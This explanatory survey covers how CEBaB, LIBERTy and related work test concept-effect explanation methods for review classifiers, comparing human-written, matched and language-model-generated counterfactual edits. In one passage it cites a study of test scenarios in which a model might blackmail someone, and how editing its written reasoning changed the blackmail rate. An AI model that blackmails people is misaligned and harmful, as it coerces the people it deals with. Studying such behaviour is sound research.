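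Most of the pairs that contrast praise for the noise level with complaints about it probably come from restaurant reviews that originally didn't mention noise. These pairs show how the model would react if diners who had said nothing about noise had mentioned it. A diner bothered enough to complain may have written about little else, and changing the complaint to praise in that review could affect the model's output much more.

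Weighting can correct for differences that the dataset records. Suppose better food adds one star to reviews that started with one or two stars, and two stars to the rest. In CEBaB, 63% of the original reviews are in the first group, so the average effect is 1.37 stars. Reweighting for a chain with only 20% of its reviews in that group gives an average of 1.8 stars. But weighting cannot account for how diners in 2026 differ from those in 2010, because the dataset doesn't record that.

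The chain could instead pay workers to edit its own recent reviews. At CEBaB's rate, 200 edits would cost $50 before fees and checks. With the invented noise of 0.8 stars per pair, the average would typically be off by about 0.06 stars, plus some uncertainty because the effect varies from diner to diner. The edited reviews would still carry traces of the workers' writing, so the chain should spend part of the money on edits that reword a complaint without changing the opinion.

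## Testing explanation methods against human-written pairs

Someone who has a review but no edited version of it needs an explanation method to predict a concept's effect. Abraham and colleagues built CEBaB to test how good these predictions are.

The test takes one pair at a time. Running the model on both texts and subtracting one output from the other gives the reference effect. The explanation method gets the first text and, if it can use the information, the intended change, such as food from positive to negative. It never gets the second text. It predicts how much each of the model's output probabilities will change, and its error is the average distance between prediction and reference effect over all n pairs:

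error = (1/n) × the sum of Dist(reference effect, predicted effect) over all n pairs

A lower error is better, and zero would mean that every prediction was exact.

### Three distances

Suppose a model sorts reviews into unfavourable, mixed and favourable, and a pair changes the food from good to bad. These numbers are invented:

| | Unfavourable | Mixed | Favourable | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
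| Reference effect | +0.5 | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.648 |
| Predicted effect | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.3 | 0.374 |

The length of an effect is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. CEBaB uses three distances:

- The L2 distance is the length of the difference between the two effects. Here that is √(0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.51.
- The norm difference is the difference between the two lengths, 0.648 − 0.374 = 0.27.
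- The cosine distance measures how far the two effects point in different directions. It multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the products, divides by both lengths and subtracts the result from one: 1 − 0.15 / (0.648 × 0.374) = 0.38. It is 0 for the same direction, 1 for a right angle and 2 for opposite directions.

If a prediction reversed every sign of the reference effect, its cosine distance would be 2, the maximum, and its L2 distance would be 1.30, but its norm difference would be 0. A low norm difference therefore shows only that a method gets the size of effects right. Cosine distance measures only direction, so a prediction gets the same score whether the predicted change is tiny or huge.

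### The methods of 2022

Abraham and colleagues compared seven methods:

- **Matched texts (Approx)** looks for another diner's review that has the concept labels the edited text should have, and uses the model's output for that review instead.
- **Difference of means (CONEXP)** subtracts the model's average output for reviews with one label from its average for reviews with the other. This is the confounded comparison from the first section's table, and it gives every review the same prediction.
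- **S-Learner** fits a simple statistical model that predicts the network's output from the four concept labels. It then changes one label and keeps the other three, which adjusts for confounding among the labelled concepts.
- **TCAV** finds a direction inside the network that separates reviews mentioning a concept from those that don't, and measures how strongly the output responds to a small step that way.
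- **ConceptSHAP** divides the credit for an output among the concepts, by comparing what a classifier can predict with and without each one.
- **INLP** removes whatever a series of linear classifiers can use to recognize the concept from the network's internal representation of the review, then computes the output from what remains.
- **CausaLM** retrains the language model so that its representation no longer reveals the concept but still carries information about the concept most correlated with it.

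Abraham and colleagues had to adapt some of these methods to fit the test. TCAV originally reports the share of examples for which the model responds positively to a concept, and ConceptSHAP divides a model's accuracy among concepts. The adapted versions of both predict changes in probability for a single review, so a bad score is evidence against those versions, but not necessarily against the methods as originally used.

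The table shows the explanation methods' errors for BERT as a classifier of one-to-five-star ratings. The brackets show the range across BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and an LSTM (an older kind of network). The random baseline subtracts one random set of probabilities from another.

| Method | Cosine | L2 | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.00 (1.00–1.00) | 0.94 (0.81–0.97) | 0.67 (0.52–0.72) |
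| Approx | 0.61 (0.59–0.64) | 0.81 (0.72–0.86) | 0.44 (0.41–0.50) |
| Difference of means | 0.72 (0.67–0.74) | 0.82 (0.68–0.86) | 0.62 (0.47–0.67) |
| S-Learner | 0.63 (0.59–0.64) | 0.74 (0.60–0.78) | 0.54 (0.40–0.59) |
| TCAV | 1.00 (1.00–1.02) | 0.82 (0.68–0.85) | 0.78 (0.65–0.83) |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 (1.00–1.11) | 1.25 (1.03–1.27) | 0.56 (0.46–0.61) |
| INLP | 0.59 (0.58–1.00) | 0.80 (0.72–0.84) | 0.73 (0.58–0.81) |
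| CausaLM | 0.78 (0.77–1.00) | 0.86 (0.76–0.90) | 0.68 (0.52–0.76) |

Abraham and colleagues found it striking that Approx, a simple baseline, beat almost every other method. They call it the best method for both direction and magnitude. The scores support this for magnitude, where Approx has the lowest norm difference for three of the four models and is 0.01 above the lowest for the fourth. On the cosine distance, which measures direction, INLP is slightly ahead for BERT and RoBERTa but no better than random for GPT-2. On the L2 distance, S-Learner is best for all four models.

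The ranking also depends on how many classes the model predicts. When BERT classifies reviews as either favourable or unfavourable, Approx has a lower L2 error (0.19) than S-Learner (0.31), but S-Learner has the lower error when BERT predicts a rating from one to five stars.

### What matching by label gets right and wrong

If the goal is "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter", a review of cold soup in a lovely room with a surly waitress has the right labels, but a different diner wrote it about a different restaurant, in almost entirely different words. Approx also has to predict the labels before it can match reviews by them. The classifiers that Abraham and colleagues trained for this kind of task scored between 0.82 and 0.90 on the test reviews, where 1 is perfect, so some matches have the wrong labels.

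These incidental differences in wording and situation make each of Approx's predictions noisy, which increases the L2 distance. They affect the norm difference less, because a prediction that misses in a random direction can still be about as long as a real effect. S-Learner's predictions behave more like averages, in which such differences cancel out, so they tend to be closer to the reference effect but too short. Averaging the model's output over ten matched reviews would probably lower Approx's L2 error and might raise its norm difference.

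Predicting that nothing ever changes would be a harder baseline to beat than random guessing. Its L2 error equals the average length of the reference effects, which we can estimate from the published scores. For the LSTM, CausaLM's L2 error and norm difference are both 0.76, and its cosine distance is 1.00. The L2 error and norm difference can be equal only if the predictions point in the same direction as the reference effects or have almost no length. The cosine distance rules out the same direction, so CausaLM must have predicted almost no change, and the LSTM's reference effects must average about 0.76 in length.

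Approx, which borrows another diner's review, has an L2 error of 0.86 for the LSTM. This is worse than assuming that the concept had no effect. The same reasoning applied to TCAV's scores suggests that assuming no effect would give an error of about 0.8 for BERT, roughly the same as Approx and INLP. S-Learner, at 0.74, is the only method from 2022 that is clearly better than assuming no effect.

### Some methods did not know which way the concept would change

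Approx, S-Learner and the difference of means use the intended change, while TCAV, ConceptSHAP, INLP and CausaLM do not. This puts the latter four at a disadvantage that has little to do with how well they explain the model's output.

Suppose a review doesn't mention noise, one edit calls the restaurant quiet, another calls it loud, and the two edits have exactly opposite effects. A method that isn't given the direction of the edit makes the same prediction for both. If the cosine distance from that prediction to one effect is 1 − a, the distance to the other is 1 + a, so the average is always 1, the same as for random guessing.

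For other reviews, a method can get the direction of the rating change right from the original alone. If a review praises the food, the edit can only turn the praise into a complaint or remove it, and both usually lower the rating. This may be how INLP reached 0.59.

INLP and CausaLM also predict only the effect of removing a concept, but 39% of CEBaB's edit pairs reverse an opinion instead. Removing praise of the food lowers BERT's rating by less than half as much as replacing it with criticism does, so even a perfect prediction of the removal effect would be far too small for those pairs. Scoring these methods only on pairs in which a mention disappears would be fairer, but it wouldn't measure how well they explain other edits.

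Abraham and colleagues suggested that INLP might improve if it could use the intended change. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, tried something close to this. Their method splits a review's internal representation into a part that carries the concept and a part that doesn't. It keeps the second part, replaces the first with the corresponding part from texts that have the target label, and averages the results. They applied it to the split found by INLP and to the one found by LEACE, a newer method for erasing concepts. The errors for five-star BERT are:

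| Method | Cosine | L2 | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, concept removed | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| INLP, concept replaced | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| LEACE, concept removed | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| LEACE, concept replaced | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

Replacing the concept improved all three distances. But for GPT-2, no version had a cosine distance below 0.98, so the improvement depends on the model. Guerner and colleagues report that their method occasionally beats the others, but the "best" earlier scores they list leave out Approx. For BERT, they give 0.54 as the best earlier norm difference, although Approx had 0.44. For GPT-2 with two classes, their L2 error of 0.28 beats the listed 0.29 but not Approx's 0.19. Their cosine distances of 0.54 for BERT and 0.56 for RoBERTa are lower than any from 2022 for the same model, so the gains in direction do hold up.

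Lemberger and Saillenfest also replace the concept instead of removing it, using a regression to predict what the concept part would look like for a review with the target label. With a simple classifier on top of a frozen BERT, their method had an L2 error of 0.71 and a norm difference of 0.41, compared with 0.81 and 0.49 for Approx. Approx was slightly better on direction, at 0.83 against 0.87.

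The paper describes its average effects as well aligned with the reference effects, but this overstates the agreement for service. Turning a complaint about service into praise raised the classifier's rating by 1.36 stars, while the paper's method predicted 2.02. The prediction for food was closer, at 2.15 stars against an actual 1.83.

Their results also show why errors from different papers are hard to compare. Approx's error, measured by cosine distance, was 0.83 in their test but 0.61 for BERT in the original test, although both tests used CEBaB and a version of BERT. The classifiers differed, and the pairs may have been selected differently.

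### One edit per goal sets a floor on the error

The worker could have written many complaints about the lobster, and an explanation method has no information about which one they wrote. At best, it can predict the average effect over all of them, which will still differ from most of the individual reference effects.

For squared L2 distances, the two sources of error simply add up on average:

measured error² = method's own error² + wording noise²

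Suppose the wording noise is 0.40 and two methods have true errors of 0.30 and 0.50. Their measured errors are √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.50 and √(0.25 + 0.16) = 0.64. The second method's true error is 67% larger than the first's, but its measured error is only 28% larger. A perfect method would still have a measured error of 0.40. CEBaB averages distances rather than squared distances, so the formula doesn't hold exactly there, but noise narrows the gaps between methods in a similar way.

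With the norm difference, random variation in workers' wording can even rank a wrong method above a perfect one. Suppose a restaurant's noise level has no effect on the model's output, but the words a worker adds shift the output by 0.3 in some arbitrary direction. A perfect method predicts no change and gets an error of 0.3, while a method that predicts a shift of length 0.3 in the wrong direction gets an error of zero. Approx may benefit from this, because its predictions contain the same kind of random variation as the reference effects.

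Comparing the model's outputs for CEBaB's 176 double edits would show how high the floor is. Until someone does this, small differences between methods deserve caution. The BERT cosine distances of 0.59 for INLP, 0.61 for Approx and 0.63 for S-Learner have standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.03, but these reflect only variation across the five training runs, not the choice of edits or reviews. A better check would be to compute the difference between two methods on each pair, then repeatedly resample the original reviews to see how much the average difference varies. Some of the noise would cancel because both methods are compared with the same reference effects.

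### Training an explanation method on the edits

None of the methods in the 2022 comparison learned from CEBaB's edit pairs, but Wu and colleagues used them to train Causal Proxy Models. A proxy starts as a copy of the model it has to explain. It learns to reproduce that model's output for the original review, and to predict the model's output for the edited review from only the original and a marker for the intended change, such as "food: negative". After training, it no longer needs edited texts.

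Another version overwrites a small part of the proxy's internal state with the same part of its state for a review that has the target label, instead of using a marker. This forces the proxy to store its information about each concept in a known place.

Wu and colleagues trained proxies on two kinds of pairs. One set had 19,684 pairs written by crowdworkers. The other had 74,574 pairs in which the second text was a different review with the right labels, chosen as in Approx. These are the errors for five-star BERT:

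| Method | Training pairs | Cosine | L2 | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 2022 score on each distance | none | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | matched by label | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| S-Learner | edited by people | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Proxy with marker | matched by label | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Proxy with marker | edited by people | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Proxy with replaced state | edited by people | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

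The proxies beat every score from 2022, even with matched texts, which cost nothing extra once the reviews have labels. S-Learner hardly benefits from the human edits, so the extra data alone can't explain the improvement. S-Learner reduces each review to four labels, and more examples can't restore the information this leaves out. A language model that writes its own edited text, using some of the human edits as examples, scored almost as well as the proxies.

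No method can predict the noise that comes from wording, so this noise sets a floor on L2 error. For BERT, the floor is at most 0.45, because the proxy reached that error. S-Learner's error of 0.74 was therefore at least 0.29 above the floor. It is still unclear whether the remaining 0.45 is mostly noise or mostly error that a better method could avoid.

Wu and colleagues conclude that explanation methods depend on the quality of their training texts, and that human edits are better than matched texts. Another possible reason for the gap is that the same pool of workers wrote the edits for training and testing. A proxy trained on human edits can learn how these workers usually write a complaint, including habits that diners don't share. Predicting those habits lowers the error in this test but wouldn't help a restaurant chain that wants to know what diners would write. Testing both kinds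 of proxy on edits by new workers, preferably people describing meals they had eaten, would show how much of the advantage remains.

A proxy can also replace the model it explains. The version with the replaced state scored 0.69 at predicting star ratings, close to BERT's 0.70 (1 is perfect), and its L2 error in explaining its own output was 0.38. Someone who can choose a model may therefore get better explanations by using the proxy both to predict and to explain, but this does not help anyone who has to explain a model already in use.

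### Later uses of the test

The errors above all come from small classifiers designed in 2019 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of how well the same methods would explain a current language model.

*Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) uses CEBaB for another purpose, as a set of labelled reviews whose star ratings are to be inferred from the four concepts. That task needs the concept labels but doesn't require a method to predict what would happen if one of the concepts changed.

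*Walk the Talk* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models that answer questions and explain their answers. It compares the effect an explanation implies with the effect of actually changing a concept in the question. Its scores can't be compared with CEBaB's because it uses questions about medicine and social bias. But it gives each estimated effect a 90% credible interval, a range that has a 90% probability of containing the true effect if the statistical model is right. CEBaB calculates its error as if every reference effect were exact. Adding intervals would show which reference effects are too uncertain to count against a method.

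Toker and colleagues keep CEBaB's error measure for LIBERTy and add order-faithfulness, which checks whether an explanation ranks the effects of two possible changes, such as worse food and worse service, in the same order as the reference does. A method that underestimates every effect by half would score badly on L2 distance but could still get every order right, which is enough for a restaurant chain deciding whether to hire a cook or retrain its waiters.

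Wording noise is still a problem for order-faithfulness. Each comparison on CEBaB would involve two edits, and BERT's average effects for changing service and ambiance from negative to positive differ by only 0.15 stars. One harshly worded complaint could easily reverse the order of the two effects for a particular review, and a correct explanation would then count as a mistake.

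## Pairs written by language models

A language model can write the missing review in a few seconds, and it can easily write several versions of it. Gat and colleagues use such edits to explain another model's output. They have a language model edit the review, run the explained model on the original and the edit, and take the difference between the two outputs as the predicted effect. They then measure the prediction's error against CEBaB's human-written edits.

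### Deciding what the prompt holds fixed

A prompt of this kind names one change and lists what must stay the same. For a review that complains about a rude waiter, it might read:

> Rewrite this restaurant review as if the service had been good instead of bad. Leave what it says about the food, ambiance and noise level unchanged. Reply with the new review only.

The list comes from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. In the graph for CEBaB, an unobserved state of the world affects all four concepts, so good service and good food tend to occur together. A language model that has learned from such reviews may improve the food when asked to improve only the service, unless the prompt forbids it. Formally, the list must meet Pearl's back-door criterion. It must block every path from the target concept to the model's output that begins with an arrow into the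 target concept, and it must leave out anything the target concept affects.

The prompt must not hold the diner's star rating fixed, because all four concepts affect it. If a prompt asked for bad service and the same five stars, the language model would have to compensate elsewhere in the review, perhaps by adding a free dessert.

Concepts that the target affects go on the list of things to keep unchanged only when measuring a direct effect. Gat and colleagues give the example of a patient's message about a bad cough, a sore throat and a lost sense of taste, where the cough may have caused the sore throat. To measure the cough's direct effect, they told GPT-4 to keep both other symptoms unchanged. To measure its total effect, they told it to keep only the loss of taste unchanged and mentioned that a cough can affect the throat. By their reading, the sore throat stayed the same in the first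 message GPT-4 wrote and got milder in the second. Nothing ensures that the sore throat gets milder in these texts as often as it would in patients, and the paper leaves that problem to future research.

Prompts meant only to flip a classifier's prediction usually don't include such a list. In *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation*, Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues (2024) first ask a language model which words led to the prediction, then ask it to change as few of them as possible. The language model therefore chooses which concept to change, as the worker does when told to reverse a film review.

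### How close the generated texts come to the workers' edits

Gat and colleagues tested all 24 concept changes in CEBaB (four concepts, each with six possible changes among three values). They explained the predictions of five models. DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa were trained to predict star ratings from CEBaB's original reviews, while two versions of Meta's Llama 2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, rated the reviews without that training.

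ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and T5 produced the edits. ChatGPT received either instructions alone or instructions with three human edits per concept as examples. T5, a much smaller model that turns one text into another, was first trained on CEBaB's large set of human-written pairs.

The competing methods all pick an existing review with the target label. The simplest picks one at random, while Approx picks one that also matches the original review on the other three concepts. The most elaborate method trains a network to place a review close to its ChatGPT-written edits and far from edits that changed the wrong concept, then picks the nearest candidate.

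| Source of the substitute text | Average error, one text | Average error, ten texts | L2 error for BERT, one text | L2 error for BERT, ten texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| ChatGPT with examples | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| ChatGPT without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Nearest review, trained network | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
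| Approx | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Random review with the target label | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

The average error combines CEBaB's three distances across the five models. Generated texts had a much lower average error than matched ones, although Toker and colleagues later found the opposite ranking on their own data. For BERT, assuming that a concept has no effect would give an L2 error of about 0.8. Even ChatGPT without examples does far better than that, but a single Approx match does not.

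T5's lead over ChatGPT may partly reflect the workers' habits. Both T5 and the proxy models were trained on edits by the same pool of workers who wrote the test edits. ChatGPT needed only 12 human edits as examples, which would cost $3 at CEBaB's rate.

The trained network's accuracy depends little on ChatGPT-written text. Removing all such text from its training raised its L2 error across the five models only from 0.65 to 0.66. Its average error fell to 0.09 when the candidates included CEBaB's human edits, but it could then pick the reference text itself, so this result shows that it can recognize an edit that is among the candidates.

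### What averaging ten texts removes

Averaging helped every method. Averaging over ten random reviews with the target label gave a lower average error (0.54) than using one review that Approx had matched on all four concepts (0.58). Averaging also improved Approx's L2 distance without worsening its norm difference, which went from 0.45 to 0.43 for BERT.

The drop in error from averaging ten generated edits gives a rough idea of how much their wording varies. If squared errors add up, which is only roughly true here, averaging removes nine tenths of the squared wording noise. T5's error drops from 0.42 to 0.36, which implies wording noise of about 0.23. The error for ChatGPT with examples drops from 0.45 to 0.42, which implies about 0.17. So ChatGPT's ten edits probably differed less in their effect on BERT than T5's did.

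By the same arithmetic, an unlimited number of edits would reduce T5's error only to about 0.35 and ChatGPT's to about 0.42. The remaining error comes from the wording of the one human edit and from systematic differences between the machine's edits and the workers'. T5's score of 0.36 also sets a tighter upper limit on the noise in the human edits than the best proxy model's 0.45, if the two tests are comparable. They seem to be, since Approx has an L2 error of 0.81 for BERT in both.

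Adding more matches eventually increases the error, because later matches resemble the review less and less. For DistilBERT, the trained network's L2 error was lowest with about 20 matches, and with 100 it was back to its level with one.

### A theorem about ranking effects

Gat and colleagues proposed order-faithfulness as a minimum requirement for explanations, and LIBERTy later turned it into a score. A method meets it if the method ranks food above service in average effect exactly when food's true average effect is larger. Someone who wants to know whether gender affects a hiring model's output more than experience does needs a method that meets at least this requirement.

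Their theorem has two halves. The first says that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful. The proof starts from this definition of an approximate counterfactual:

f(approximate text) = f(true counterfactual text) + error, where the error averages zero

If the errors average zero, the model's average score for the approximate texts equals its average score for the true ones, which is E[f(X) | do(C = c′)]. The same holds for c. The difference between the two averages is then exactly the average concept effect, and two methods that give the same numbers also give the same order.

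The second half is about methods that use only ordinary texts, the model's outputs and the labels of the target concept. Each such method gets the order wrong for some different model in a slightly different world.

Suppose good food adds 1.5 stars to a model's score and good service adds 1, and that in ordinary reviews the food is bad exactly when the cook is incompetent. A second model gives the same scores, except that it adds a star when the food is bad and subtracts one when other signs in the text indicate an incompetent cook. These adjustments cancel in ordinary reviews, so the two models give identical scores. But if someone edits a review to make the food good and leaves the incompetent cook in place, the second model no longer adds the extra star but still subtracts one. Its food effect is therefore 0.5 stars, less than its service effect. A method that uses only ordinary reviews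 must rank food and service the same way for both models, so its ranking is wrong for one of them.

(In the printed proof, the signs of the bonus and the penalty are the other way round. That would widen the gap between the two effects instead of reversing their order, but swapping the signs repairs the argument.)

The second half is a substantive result about the limits of ordinary data, but the first half follows almost entirely from its definition. It doesn't show that the errors in edits by ChatGPT, or by anyone else, average zero. A matched review fails the definition if a hidden confounder makes the match systematically different, and an edit fails it if the editor always exaggerates.

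### Do real edits have errors that average zero?

Probably not, since side edits in CEBaB's printed examples tend to exaggerate effects, and the GPT-4o rewrites in the RATE experiments kept correcting typos.

*Compared to What?* (2026) argues that the problem is built into language. Swapping a single word in a prompt also alters grammatical links and word statistics, so every edit is a compound treatment. The paper cites three responses from the causal literature: narrow the intervention until its wording no longer matters, vary the wording and check that the effect is stable, or find conditions under which an average over wordings is still meaningful. Averaging ten ChatGPT edits is closest to the third, but it gives an average over ChatGPT's wordings, when a restaurant chain needs one over diners' wordings.

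There is also evidence that an edit's effect depends on who writes it. *Thought Branches* (2025) replaced sentences in a model's written reasoning in test scenarios where the model might blackmail someone. Handwritten replacements and sentences from another model changed the blackmail rate only a little, while replacements sampled from the same model at that point in its reasoning sometimes eliminated blackmail. This is a special case because a model that is still writing its reasoning can ignore or overwrite a sentence that doesn't fit, which a review classifier can't do. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that errors average zero no matter who writes the edit.

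A correct ranking requires less than the theorem assumes, though. If the edits for two concepts have average errors b₁ and b₂, then:

estimated difference between the effects = true difference + (b₁ − b₂)

The estimated order is correct as long as b₁ − b₂ is too small to reverse the true difference. For BERT on CEBaB, the average effects were 1.42 stars for service and 1.27 for ambiance. If edits exaggerated both effects by 0.3 stars, the order would still be correct. If they exaggerated service by 0.1 and ambiance by 0.3, the estimates would be 1.52 and 1.57, and the order would be wrong. Food, at 1.90 stars, would rank first in both cases. *VoirDire* likewise requires only that unintended changes have small effects compared with the intended one.

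Researchers could test the assumption by comparing ChatGPT's edits with workers' edits of the same reviews, one concept at a time, and keeping the sign of each difference. If the two sets of edits gave different average effects, at least one set would violate the assumption. The published error scores can't be used to test for this difference because they are distances, which don't include the sign.

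### People and models editing the same kind of text

*People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to directly comparing human and machine edits. The task was to make sexist or hateful messages harmless with minimal edits and, for hate speech, to do the reverse as well. Crowdworkers and experts had written the human versions for earlier projects. The machine versions came from ChatGPT, from Flan-T5, a smaller model that follows instructions, and from Polyjuice, a version of GPT-2 trained to produce variations of a sentence.

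Two of the researchers labelled 100 edits from each program for each task without looking at the originals. The failure rate below for Flan-T5 and Polyjuice is calculated from the published totals.

| Writer | Failed to change the label (sexism, hate speech) | Average tokens changed | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | failures removed beforehand | 2.4, 6.7 | 0.81, 0.73 |
| ChatGPT | 14%, 42% | 11.6, 14.5 | 0.67, 0.67 |
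| Flan-T5 and Polyjuice | about 79%, 84% | 1.7 to 2.6 | 0.86 to 0.91 |

The smaller models often made trivial changes. For example, Flan-T5 changed a claim that men are more willing than women to take risks into a claim that men are less willing, which is still a sexist generalization. In the sexism task, ChatGPT usually followed the prompt but rewrote much more of the text than people did. It may therefore have made more edits unrelated to sexism, although Sen and colleagues did not count them.

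The comparison was not quite fair, because the earlier projects had removed failed human edits and nobody removed the failed edits by language models. Even so, the models' 42% failure rate is far higher than that of careful human workers. Kaushik and colleagues rejected only about 2% of their workers' film review revisions.

Sen and colleagues also used the edits to train classifiers, which they tested on other datasets. For hate speech, human edits worked best and ChatGPT's came second. For sexism, a mixture of human and machine edits worked best. These results, like those of the earlier training studies, don't show how accurately the edits measure a concept's effect.

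Other tests suggest that success depends heavily on the task. Li, Xu and colleagues found in *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation* (2023) that language models were promising in most cases but weak at harder tasks, such as changing the relation between two entities in a sentence. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) used a program to change the logic of research papers, and annotators judged 88% of the changes correct and 91.3% plausible. *iFlip* (2026) reports that two earlier prompting methods often changed only some mentions of an entity and sometimes produced unnatural text.

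Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, had five models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families edit news items, film review sentences and inference examples. Ninety people then chose labels for samples of the edited texts. Judged by their choices, the edits had changed the label in every inference example and in 62% to 87% of the news items, depending on the model and the prompting method. For film sentences, which seem the easiest of the three, the range was only 42% to 73%.

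None of these newer studies has people edit the same texts as the model, so they can show that a particular model fails, but not whether the best models of 2026 edit better or worse than crowdworkers. ChatGPT's failure rates come from a model several generations old, and a current one would probably do better.

Each human-written edit in CEBaB cost 25 cents, while GPT-4o's rewrites for RATE cost about an eighth of a cent each. Speed matters more to someone who needs explanations immediately. For 100 reviews, ChatGPT took 245 seconds to write one edit of each and T5 took 84 seconds, while the trained matching network took 0.27 seconds.

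### When GPT-4 writes the reference texts

Because good human-written benchmarks are rare, Gat and colleagues had GPT-4 build a new benchmark. They started with 4,000 tweets about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism or Hillary Clinton. The task is stance detection, which means judging whether the writer supports, opposes or is neutral towards the subject. The concepts to change were the writer's age, gender and job.

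GPT-4 rewrote 70% of the tweets to suit an assigned profile, such as an elderly farmer. It then wrote six counterfactual texts as references for each of the 500 test tweets. ChatGPT's edits, one of the explanation methods tested, had an average error of 0.39, compared with 0.59 for the trained matching network and 0.66 for random matches. Matching was at a disadvantage here because the candidates were always tweets about a different subject.

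When GPT-4 rewrote a tweet to sound like a teenage girl's, it started with "OMG, like, I totally need feminism". Its farmer version mentioned being out in the fields. The references therefore measure how a stance model reacts to GPT-4's portrayal of a farmer, and real farmers may tweet about feminism without mentioning fields.

GPT-4 also produced new stance labels for the tweets, and one of the two explained models was trained on them. GPT-4 labeled 64.8% of the tweets neutral, compared with 25.5% in the original human labels, and the writer's profile had only weak effects on the model trained on GPT-4's labels. For that model, ChatGPT's single edits had an L2 error of 0.22 but a cosine distance of 0.74, and random guessing gives a cosine distance of about 1. When the true effects are small, edits that barely change the model's output have a low L2 error, so much of ChatGPT's advantage on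 that measure may come from leaving most of the tweet unchanged.

### Related models as writer, subject and judge

The stance benchmark used two models from the same company on both sides of the comparison. If both of them put farmers in fields, the two texts will agree, and the error will be low whether or not farmers write that way. Suppose GPT-4's wording and ChatGPT's wording each shift a model's output by −0.2 from what a real farmer's tweet would have produced. The shifts cancel when the researchers compare the two effects, and the measured error is zero. Gat and colleagues acknowledge that the references in this test are also model-generated. Their CEBaB result is stronger evidence, because people wrote those references. (Newer models may have seen CEBaB in training, since it has been public since 2022, and could then reproduce the workers' edits from memory.)

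A related problem arises when a model edits the texts used to explain its own output. For example, it will tend to describe a bad meal in phrases typical of its own writing, and it may respond to those phrases differently than to a diner's own words.

The third role is judging. Wang and colleagues compared 15 judge models with the human labels. The judges that agreed most closely with people were from a different family than the model that wrote the edits and had no extra training on the task. But the published differences suggest that using a judge from the same family is only part of the problem. When Llama 3 70B edited film sentences with the two-step prompt, people found that 42% of the edits had changed the label. The figure was about 86% with Llama 3 70B as the judge, and about 85% and 74% with two unrelated judges, Phi-4 and Mistral Large. These judge figures are calculated from the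 published differences. The paper says it subtracted the human figure from the judge's, but that would put some judges above 100%, so the subtraction must run the other way. People saw only 45 edits per model and dataset, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but all three judges counted far too many edits as label changes.

Using an unrelated model as the judge is therefore sensible but not sufficient. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which generates alternative versions of student writing, took this precaution by choosing competing writing models from a different family than its scoring model. For *iFlip*, human and model ratings agreed fairly well, although the model gave more extreme scores. Those ratings measured how good an edit seemed, not whether it changed only the intended concept.

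A researcher using generated pairs can have two unrelated models write them and compare the effects. If the effects disagree, the wording of at least one model is distorting them. If they agree, the models may still share a pattern of wording, since language models are trained on much the same internet text. A few hundred edits by people would help expose such a pattern.

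## Pairs generated from a fully specified causal model

Nobody knows everything that led to a diner's review, so neither a crowdworker nor a language model can work out exactly what the same diner would have written if the lobster had been worse. In LIBERTy, Toker and colleagues avoid this problem by inventing the causes. They write a causal model as a set of equations, use it to generate facts about a fictional person, and have GPT-4o turn those facts into a text. To make the second text of the pair, they change one fact, compute its consequences with the same equations, and run GPT-4o again. The second text is a structural counterfactual, meaning one computed from a fully specified causal model with its background variables held fixed.

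### From equations to a text

LIBERTy has three causal models, each with eight or nine variables including the label to be predicted. Some concepts affect others, unlike in CEBaB's graph. In the model for job applications, for example, gender affects education, which affects work experience. An equation computes each variable from its causes and a random number, which stands for everything else that might have influenced the variable.

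The situation u consists of the random numbers, a persona (a few facts about the person's life) and a template (an outline for the text). For the job applications, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 990 personas and turned 342 real personal statements into 1,235 templates. GPT-4o receives the concept values, a persona and a template, but not the causal graph.

GPT-4o writes at temperature zero, so it always picks the most probable next token. If it picked tokens at random, two texts could differ because of unrecorded random choices. Without the personas and templates, however, GPT-4o would write only one text at this setting for each combination of concept values, and these texts would all tell much the same story.

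### The same applicant as a man

One of LIBERTy's published examples is a personal statement by a 41-year-old Black woman in digital marketing. She has a high school education, nine years of experience and low socioeconomic status. Suppose we want to know how a hiring model would have rated her if she had been a man.

The procedure has three steps, which come from Pearl:

1. Fix the background. For a real applicant, this would mean inferring the random numbers from what we know about her. Here the program drew them itself, so it only has to look them up.
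2. Change the concept. The program sets gender to male and leaves age and race alone.
3. Work out the consequences. The program recomputes every variable that depends on gender, and GPT-4o writes a new statement with the same persona and template.

The equations below are LIBERTy's, but the noise values are invented to fit this applicant. The model codes Black, female, high school and low status as 0, and male, bachelor's degree, medium status, ages 33 to 44 and 6 to 10 years of experience as 1. It rounds each result to the nearest allowed value.

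| Variable | Equation | Noise | As a woman | As a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise | −0.1 | 0.30: high school | 0.70: bachelor's |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.45 × education + 0.25 × age + noise | 0.1 | 0.35: low | 0.80: medium |
| Experience | 0.5 × age + 0.3 × education + noise | 0.2 | 0.70: 6–10 years | 1.00: 6–10 years |
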